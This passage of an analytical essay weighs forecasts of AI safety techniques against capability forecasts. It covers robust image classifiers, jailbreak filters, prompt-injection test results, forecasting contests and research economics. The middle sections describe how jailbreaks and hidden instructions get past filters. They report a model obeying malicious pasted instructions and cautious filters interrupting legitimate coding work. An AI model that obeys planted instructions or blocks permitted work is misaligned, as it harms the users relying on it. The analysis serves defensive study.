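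Defences kept failing when researchers tested them properly. In 2020 a group that included Carlini got around all 13 published defences it examined. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues got around 12 defences for language models. In the original tests, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences, but more than 90% of the new attacks worked against most of them. Inventors usually test a defence with existing attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. First reports of success therefore deserve less trust in this field than in most others.

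### How far image models still are from people

The best long-running measure is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a fixed set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as frogs and lorries, and lets attackers change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Entrants in a forecasting contest that began in 2021 made yearly predictions of the score on this test, so the test is one of the few safety measures with dated forecasts.

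Ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. By early 2024 the best defence on the leaderboard scored only 71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised this to 74% and asked whether more computing power could close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial training data, and fitted the results to this formula:

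$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $L$ the loss under attack. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ does not. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the artificial images, so better images also lower the loss. With perfect images and unlimited scale, the formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%.

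People would not score 100% on this test, because the attack sometimes alters a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues found this when they showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimate that it happens in about 10% of cases, which puts human performance near 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that the best network, which was 26 points short of a perfect score, was about 16 points behind people.

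Closing those 16 points by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The network that scored 74% used a little over $10^{21}$, almost a billion times fewer. The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, and better methods could lower it a great deal. The same study found a way to match the previous record with 20% less training computation. Still, a company could not have solved the problem just by spending more on the 2024 methods, even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

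Robust image classification is therefore at the first delivery stage, success on a small case, and that success is only partial. Adversarial training has steadily improved but has not produced a classifier that meets the requirements of the bird-or-bicycle contest.

### Filters that guard a language model

Language models face two main threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help with something the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads while doing the user's work.

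Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests, but this has never stopped every jailbreak. Anthropic therefore put separate filters around the model, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate many examples. Developers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The training data include many harmless questions so that the filters learn not to block everything on a sensitive subject. If a new threat appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

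Outside testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filters, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then revised it into a version that was practical to use. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public trial of the revised filters in February 2025, four people got past them on all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

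*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both the extra compute and the refusals. Its main filter reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A filter that needs little compute checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. For example, if the first filter adds 1% to the compute for each exchange and passes on one in 20 to a second filter that adds 25%, the average increase is 1% + 25%/20, or 2.25%. The system also uses probes, the simple readers of a model's internal activity that did so well against sparse autoencoders. Together these changes made the filters use about 40 times less compute than a version that ran the full exchange filter every time, and they refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

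Anthropic had filters of this kind running on Claude Opus 4 by May 2025, less than four months after the first paper. Anthropic now needs such filters to sell its strongest models widely. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same model, and that strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the filters to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and found that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

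That caution still hinders some users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than its less restricted counterpart on a coding benchmark because the cybersecurity filter interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the developer's published account of how it tested the model, describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works on reducing false alarms. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

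### Resisting hidden instructions

Hidden instructions are harder to filter by subject, because a malicious request to forward a file can look just like a normal one. Anthropic uses two further layers of protection in many of its products, and an attack has to get past both. A probe flags anything the model reads that looks like a planted instruction, and a second classifier can block a dangerous action before the model carries it out.

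The most detailed published figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. In the table, "filters" means protection specifically against hidden instructions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded, without filters | With filters | Scenarios broken at least once, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
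| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The last column matters because an attacker may be able to try again, so a low average success rate per attempt can still leave many tasks unsafe. In the coding tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 45% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, that figure would be about 98%, so some scenarios were much easier to break than others.

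Fable 5.1 did much better against a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from the public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Among the other companies' models that Anthropic lists, the best was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic cautions that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, and its coding results show how much the success rate can depend on the attacker. The older attacker succeeded 2.68% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and the stronger one succeeded 90.93% of the time against the same model.

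Anthropic regards the stronger test as much harsher than real life. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. Real attackers rarely know exactly what task an agent is doing, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is a fair point about typical criminals, but it is less reassuring about a well-funded group that can buy the same products and practise on them.

Progress since early 2026 has nevertheless been fast in some settings. VentureBeat reported that in February a single attempt to fool Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test was probably about the same size as the one in the table, where Fable 5.1 failed in two scenarios. The attackers may have differed,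 but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Cheaper models have improved too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to about 0.05% of users' direct attempts to override its instructions, but to 3.77% of instructions hidden in other material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. By October, GPT-6 Sol gave way to 2.87% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's tests, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. That rate is about a quarter lower, if the two tests are comparable.

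Models can get better at resisting some attacks while getting worse at resisting others. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported, but it was more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) warned businesses about this weakness. A filter that inspects web pages and files may not catch these instructions, because they arrive in the user's own message.

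### Are the models robust, or just well guarded?

One reading of this history is that robustness in the models themselves is late, while filters around the models came quickly once companies needed them to release products. The evidence from images supports the first claim, as does the result for Opus 5, which looked robust until Gray Swan built a better attacker. The filters went from a paper to a commercial product in months and became much cheaper within a year.

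The results can also be read more favorably to the models. In the computer-use test, filters made no difference to Fable 5.1's failure rate, because the model already resisted almost every attack. In the coding test, requests that triggered the cybersecurity filter went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had made the product easier to attack in another way. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

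That zero is less impressive than it looks because the filter had already removed about 64% of the requests, and the ones left over may have been easier. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on earlier models, and one trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Robustness also doesn't simply increase with a model's general ability. Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to fool than Opus 5, a larger model, in both coding tests and in the browser test when neither had filters.

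OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the model directly. An automated attacker learns by playing against the models it attacks, and OpenAI uses the attacks it finds to train new models. This is adversarial training again, with an AI system doing the inner search for the worst case. It has the same limitation as before, because the model learns to resist the attacks that this attacker finds, and a different attacker may find others.

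Filters also had an easier task. A filter against biological weapons covers a narrow subject and can block anything doubtful, much as the programs in the bird-or-bicycle contest could decline to answer. A generally robust model has to respond correctly to every input, including those where refusing would be a failure. Filters might have arrived first even if nobody had needed them to sell a product, so their quick arrival is only suggestive evidence that customer demand was the cause.

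Robust models are also hard to call late in the strict sense, because their proponents rarely said when they would arrive. DARPA's four-year programme came closest to setting a deadline, but it began with a warning that the problem might be very hard. The pessimists of 2019 were more accurate about image models. For language models, filters and training have together reached the third delivery stage, use in production, and have made casual attacks much less likely to work. They have not reached the fourth stage, since a determined attacker could still break 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the filters on. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

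## Were forecasts of AI capabilities more accurate?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest that covered three AI capabilities and one safety technique, the robust classification of small CIFAR-10 pictures. A year later, all three capabilities had advanced further than the forecasters expected, and robustness had advanced less. That fits the comparison claim that safety techniques miss their predicted dates by more than capabilities do. But two of the capability forecasts were much less accurate than the robustness forecast.

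### Three capabilities and a safety technique in one contest

The contest used four benchmarks:

- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions
- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition
- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the RobustBench test of image classifiers under attack

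Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They spread probabilities over the possible scores, so we can check their confidence as well as their best guesses.

Platforms of this kind usually pay by a rule that rewards honesty. One such rule, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%, so they should expect to earn less if they exaggerate.

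These were the forecasts and results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.8 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above 1 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.16 |

The last column divides the actual rise in the record by the rise forecasters expected. A value above 1 means progress was faster than predicted, the opposite of what it means for the stretch ratio. From a starting record of 6.9% on MATH, forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points, and the actual gain was 43.4 points. The MMLU starting score of 44% comes from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

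The starting score for robustness was almost certainly 65.87%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gave that as the best result in March 2021. It was still the top score in October, in the table that *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) took from the RobustBench leaderboard. The forecasters therefore expected a gain of about 4.5 points, but the record rose by about 0.7 points.

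A gain of 4.5 points may have looked reasonable at the time, since the leading team's best classifier was already about five points ahead of any other team's. But Rebuffi and colleagues had warned that improvements from new training methods had slowed dramatically over the previous two years.

The ratio of 7.5 for mathematics depends heavily on the question's closing date. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the gain would have been close to zero, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics as well as robustness.

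For each result, the forecasters gave a range they thought 90% likely to contain it. The MATH and MMLU scores both came out above their ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. The robustness score was disappointing but within its range, so by the forecasters' own estimates it was not a great surprise.

Hypermind's software caused some of the overconfidence by limiting how wide a range people could enter. The prizes were also small, at about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. They could enter any range, and models' 2022 score of 50.3% was higher than about three quarters of the outcomes they considered likely for 2026.

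### Results at the later dates

Progress in mathematics continued to exceed forecasts. In 2021 the forecasters predicted scores on MATH of 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, already above the forecast for June 2025. By 2025 the best models were scoring over 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

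GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, which puts expert level at 89.8%. The best models had passed 90% by 2025.

Robust accuracy rose much more slowly. It was barely above 70% in early 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust classifiers lose, took 98 classifiers from the same leaderboard in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024. So the record had probably changed little by the contest's last closing date in June 2025.

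Stretch ratios show the same contrast. The forecasters predicted that the mathematics score would reach 52% in about 46 months. It took at most 22, for a ratio below 0.5. They predicted that the robustness score would reach 70.4% in about ten months. It reached that level after June 2022 but no later than April 2024, so its ratio is between 1 and about 3.

Some forecasts improved after the first results. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters improved less. Their median forecast for MMLU that July was 72.5%, and the actual score was again far outside their range. Steinhardt scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts in 2023,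 so the robustness forecasts were not checked as carefully the second time.

The contest included only one safety benchmark, which was academic. Nobody sells a classifier that labels tiny pictures under adversarial attack, so the benchmark is a fair example of a technique without commercial payoff, but it may be a poor guide to safety research in general. A point may also be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. The robustness record began at 66%, with human performance near 90%, whereas on MATH almost all the points were still to be gained.

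### Did other forecasters underestimate capabilities?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had more participants than Steinhardt's contest and covered many more subjects. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subject and others superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the odds that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

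| Result | Odds from experts | Odds from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were especially low. They gave a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not heard about Minerva, whose result came out around the time those answers were due.

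The experts and superforecasters did not underestimate every technology, so a general tendency to expect little progress can't explain their pessimism about AI. Both groups expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the actual 0.01 million tonnes. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. On the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

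Benchmarks may be a special case. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from another contest. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance, and worse than the Metaculus average.

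An older survey was more accurate. In 2016 Katja Grace's team asked 352 machine learning experts when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their answers for 32 narrow tasks implied that AI would be able to do about nine of them by early 2023, and the actual number was about ten. The actual number depends on some judgement, and anything from seven to 15 is defensible.

The experts' Brier score on these tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. Moving all their dates 1.5 times further away would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29. The experts as a group were therefore not consistently early or late, which corresponds to a typical stretch ratio near 1.

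This average included large errors in both directions. Planned Obsolescence points out that AI learned to use language and write programs sooner than the experts expected, while progress in games and robotics took longer. The experts' median forecast for when a robot would fold laundry as well as a person was early 2022, but none had done so a year later.

They had also given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. This had not happened by early 2023, probably because no leading laboratory seriously tried. Capabilities can also arrive late when nobody has a reason to work on them, so such delays are not unique to safety research.

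Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the accuracy of the 2016 survey "mind-boggling", but finds a second survey, which Grace's team ran in 2022, much less impressive. Experts in the 2022 survey predicted that several milestones, such as writing an essay for a high-school history class, were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. The 2016 survey's accuracy may have been partly luck.

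It would also look worse today. The experts' median forecast was that AI would take 50 years to be able to generate and prove top mathematical theorems. Ten years later, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of theorems in a matter of weeks.

### Forecasts that were too bold

People who expect AI to advance very quickly have instead overestimated progress. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached only 74.5%, which was 19% of the predicted gain. By comparison, the score on Robust CIFAR-10 rose by 16% of the predicted gain in the first year of Steinhardt's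 contest.

These two benchmarks differ greatly in commercial value. Companies make a great deal of money from models that write software, and many tune their models to do well on the software benchmark. A lack of commercial demand therefore cannot explain why the score on that benchmark was lower than forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress across all the scenario's numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or a stretch ratio of about 1.5. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

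One important measure, the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time, is hard to score because the scenario's published forecast graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace implied by the scenario's model.

A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025. They were not a neutral sample. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's own newsletter and social media. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

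| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
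| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The survey's organisers updated the figures a few weeks after it opened, so some respondents saw a lower starting score for SWE-bench, 55%. Measured from that score, the ratio would be 0.8. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that an accurate one would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion.

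The median ratio for the five benchmarks is 1.1, so these forecasters were close to right on average. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might attract scrutiny, and this expectation probably contributed to the largest benchmark error. The forecasters were most surprised by AI revenue, which they underestimated by almost half despite their unusually high expectations of the technology.

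In 2026 the error reversed again, and forecasters underestimated progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in Planned Obsolescence how long a software task AI would be able to complete. By early March her forecast looked clearly too low. The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his estimate of when AI could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

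### Self-driving cars came late despite a large market

The executives who promised self-driving cars made much larger errors than most of these forecasters. Carmakers and technology companies spent billions of dollars developing the cars because they expected an enormous market for them.

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If that counts as fulfilling the forecast, it took about eight years instead of five, a stretch ratio of 1.6. This is a generous reading, since most people lived outside the service area.

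Ford announced in August 2016 that ride-hailing services would be using its fully autonomous cars in high volume in 2021. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system. Ford's effort counts as a cancelled programme, like the machine-learning part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI.

In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. Even if that service counts as meeting his forecast, it took 3.7 times as long as he predicted.

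These dates were inaccurate even though the work had money and customers. Cars drove themselves in demonstrations for years before anyone let them carry the public without a driver, and much of the remaining work was making rare mistakes rarer. The best-known safety targets, including Amodei's goal for 2027, require the same kind of reliability.

Musk has also been too optimistic about AI in general. He predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts by named people, grades this claim "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge.

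### Comparing forecasters with forecasters, and proponents with proponents

OpenAI's four-year plan for safety research and Hypermind's forecasts of mathematics differ in who made them as well as in subject, so it is hard to tell why safety research looks very late in comparison. A paid forecaster gains from a date only if it proves accurate. Someone who runs a project is prone to the planning fallacy, and may also announce an early date to attract staff or money, or to hurry colleagues along.

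Proponents can also influence the result by working harder to meet a date, or by abandoning a project and making the date meaningless. Comparisons along each row of this table are therefore fairer than diagonal ones.

| Who gave the date | Capabilities | Safety techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with no project of their own | Mathematics and exam questions early; most 2025 benchmarks on time or early; software faults late | Robust image classification late |
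| People promoting a project | Self-driving cars late, with ratios of 1.6 and 3.7 | DARPA's broad defences late, at 1.7 or more; OpenAI's automated researcher between 0.9 and at least 1.1, depending on the standard; best-known targets not yet due |

*AI 2027* doesn't fit neatly into either row. Its authors were not building the systems they described, but they had a publicly stated view to defend. Their ratio of about 1.5 is between most forecasters' ratios and those of the car executives.

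The contrast between safety and capabilities disappears when only proponents' forecasts are compared. So far, the safety researchers' record is no worse than the car executives', though both samples are small and consist of famous promises. DARPA's ratio also depends on an assumed due date.

Independent forecasters' errors still differ in the way the comparison claim predicts. Forecasters with the same incentives, using the same platform in the same month, overestimated progress on robustness and underestimated it on three capabilities. Results on mathematics and MMLU stayed ahead of the forecasts for years afterwards, so the timing of Minerva's release does not explain why those two forecasts were too low.

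There is little evidence on the safety side. If Steinhardt's contest had asked about laundry folding instead of robust image classification, it could have suggested that robotics lags behind other capabilities. If it had instead asked about resistance to hidden instructions in the computer-use tests, which improved rapidly during 2026, safety might have come out ahead. A fair test would ask one panel of paid forecasters about several safety techniques and several capabilities over the same period, including some of each that customers pay for and some that they don't. Steinhardt's contest came closest, but only one of its four questions was about safety.

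## Why might a lack of revenue delay a technique, and has it done so in other industries?

Even a fair comparison of safety and capability forecasts would not show whether revenue explains the difference between them. Economists have studied how revenue affects research in other industries, where the records are longer. Their theory gives good reasons to expect less work on a technique that nobody pays for. Whether the technique also arrives later than predicted depends on what the forecaster assumed about funding.

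### What a firm counts and what society counts

An inventor usually keeps only part of the benefit of an invention. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites estimates that drug companies generally capture between 2% and 20% of the value of their innovations to society. Some knowledge earns nothing, so no profit-seeking firm would pay for an expensive trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the result for free. Much the same is true of a published method for checking AI models, which other developers can use without paying for it.

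In a slightly simplified version of their model, a firm invests if

$$p\,\pi \sum_{t=T}^{E-1} (\eta\delta)^t \;\ge\; c$$

whereas society would want the investment if

$$p\,v \sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \delta^t \;\ge\; c$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $c$ the cost. The product goes on sale after $T$ years, and the patent expires after $E$ years. The firm earns $\pi$ a year from the start of sales until the patent expires, when copies wipe out its profit. Society gains $v$ a year for as long as the product is useful. The factor $\delta$ reduces the value of later years, because people prefer benefits sooner and something better may replace the product. If the firm is more impatient than society, $\eta$ is below 1.

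Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a 50% chance of success and would bring society $60 million a year. Assume $\delta$ is 0.95, the firm is as patient as society, and the patent runs for 20 years from the invention. The table gives the expected value of the project today.

| Years before first sale | Value to society | Value to a firm that keeps half the yearly benefit | Value to a firm that keeps a tenth |
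|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $464 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| 15 | $278 million | $31 million | $6 million |
| 20 | $215 million | $0 | $0 |

In every row, the project's value to society exceeds its cost. A firm that keeps a tenth of the benefit would always refuse the project, and a firm that keeps half would accept it only with a five-year wait. Lengthening the wait from five years to 15 cuts the value to society by 40% but the value to the firm by 75%, because the patent term keeps running while the firm tests.

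If rivals copied the five-year product after two years of sales, the firm that keeps half would expect only about $23 million. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, describe how a firm that invents something long before its market exists may also find that a rival has improved on it by the time customers arrive. In their basic model, firms therefore wait. Leike's team at OpenAI worked on a problem that nobody had yet, which is the sort of research this model predicts firms will put off.

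Competition can also have the opposite effect, since firms racing for the same prize may together spend more than is best for society. Budish and colleagues leave such races out of their model.

### Slow work and late work

A shortage of money slows work, but it makes a forecast wrong only if the forecaster didn't expect it. If a technique needs 100 researcher-years of work, a team of 25 would finish in four years and a team of ten in ten years, ignoring coordination problems. Suppose only ten people get funding. A forecaster who expected that would correctly predict ten years, for a stretch ratio of 1. A forecaster who assumed a team of 25 would predict four years, for a ratio of 2.5.

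Proponents who publish a date partly to attract money are especially likely to assume resources that never arrive. OpenAI's four-year plan assumed computing power that the team didn't receive. A forecast can also be too cautious if the forecaster doesn't foresee a large increase in investment in a capability.

A study that finds less research where revenue is low supports only half of the revenue claim. Showing that techniques also arrive later than predicted requires comparing forecasts with results.

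### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Missing research is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of the projects that firms decided against. Budish and colleagues found a way to measure it for cancer. American regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug lengthens life, so trials take longer when patients survive longer. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for prostate cancer that had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early prostate cancer.

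The researchers matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and how far the cancer had spread. About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs survived for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. About 70% of patients with localised cancer survived that long, and about 6,000 trials were open to them. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across all the groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

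Scientists might just have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers. Blood cancers offer a way to test this, because regulators accept blood counts and bone marrow measurements as evidence that a drug for them works. These stand-ins for survival, called surrogate endpoints, allow trials to be short even if patients live for a long time. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. When patients die quickly, a surrogate saves little time, and blood cancers of this kind attracted about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

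Short trials appeal to governments as well as firms, so Budish and colleagues also compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, the length of a patent. All six drugs and vaccines that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or public money.

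The study has several weaknesses. About half the trials had no recorded sponsor. Public funders may deliberately choose what firms neglect, in which case the difference between public and private funding would be a poor measure of how far firms depart from what society wants. The study also can't separate the effect of impatience from that of patents, which matters for AI because AI companies may well be impatient but depend much less on 20-year patents. All these drugs could eventually earn money, so the results concern delayed revenue more than a lack of revenue.

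### Do larger markets bring more drugs?

Acemoglu and Linn studied the size of the revenue rather than its timing. A good new drug enlarges its own market, so comparing sales with inventions would be misleading. They instead used changes in the age of the American population, which drug research hardly affects in the short run. As the baby boomers aged between 1970 and 2000, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take.

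When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it. Potential growth counts only changes in population and income. Actual use of the drugs grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to the real market. For drugs with entirely new active ingredients, the number entering was most clearly related to the size of the market five years later. Since research takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval, companies seem to have planned for demographic change well in advance, rather than waiting for it as they do in the basic model.

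The result is somewhat fragile. For new non-generic drugs, it was no longer statistically significant when Acemoglu and Linn weighted every category equally, or when they left out antibiotics. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a much weaker response in sales data from 14 countries. They used data on deaths and national income to isolate changes in demand, and estimated that a 1% larger market brings 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would yield roughly 17% more new drugs. The response may be weaker because competition cuts profits as drugs multiply, or because new drugs become harder to find.

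Customers also influence which qualities of a product engineers improve. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold by Sears, an American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but not much more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its cost barely changed but its efficiency rose a lot, which the researchers attributed to higher energy prices. An AI company could likewise employ many researchers and still make slow progress on qualities its customers don't pay for.

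### Carbon capture and solar power

Published dates for carbon capture can be compared with results. The technique removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and usually buries it. The world benefits from the lower emissions, but the plant's owner bears the cost and gets little financial benefit unless an oil company wants the gas or a government charges for emissions.

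In its *Technology Roadmap Carbon capture and storage* (2009), the International Energy Agency, which advises industrialised countries, set out a path from four large projects to 100 by 2020. Together, the 100 projects would capture about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Every stage of the process was already technically available, but governments of rich countries would have to spend an average of $3.5–4 billion a year on demonstration projects until 2020, with a further $1.5–2.5 billion a year for projects in developing countries. The roadmap was therefore a target conditional on this spending rather than a plain forecast.

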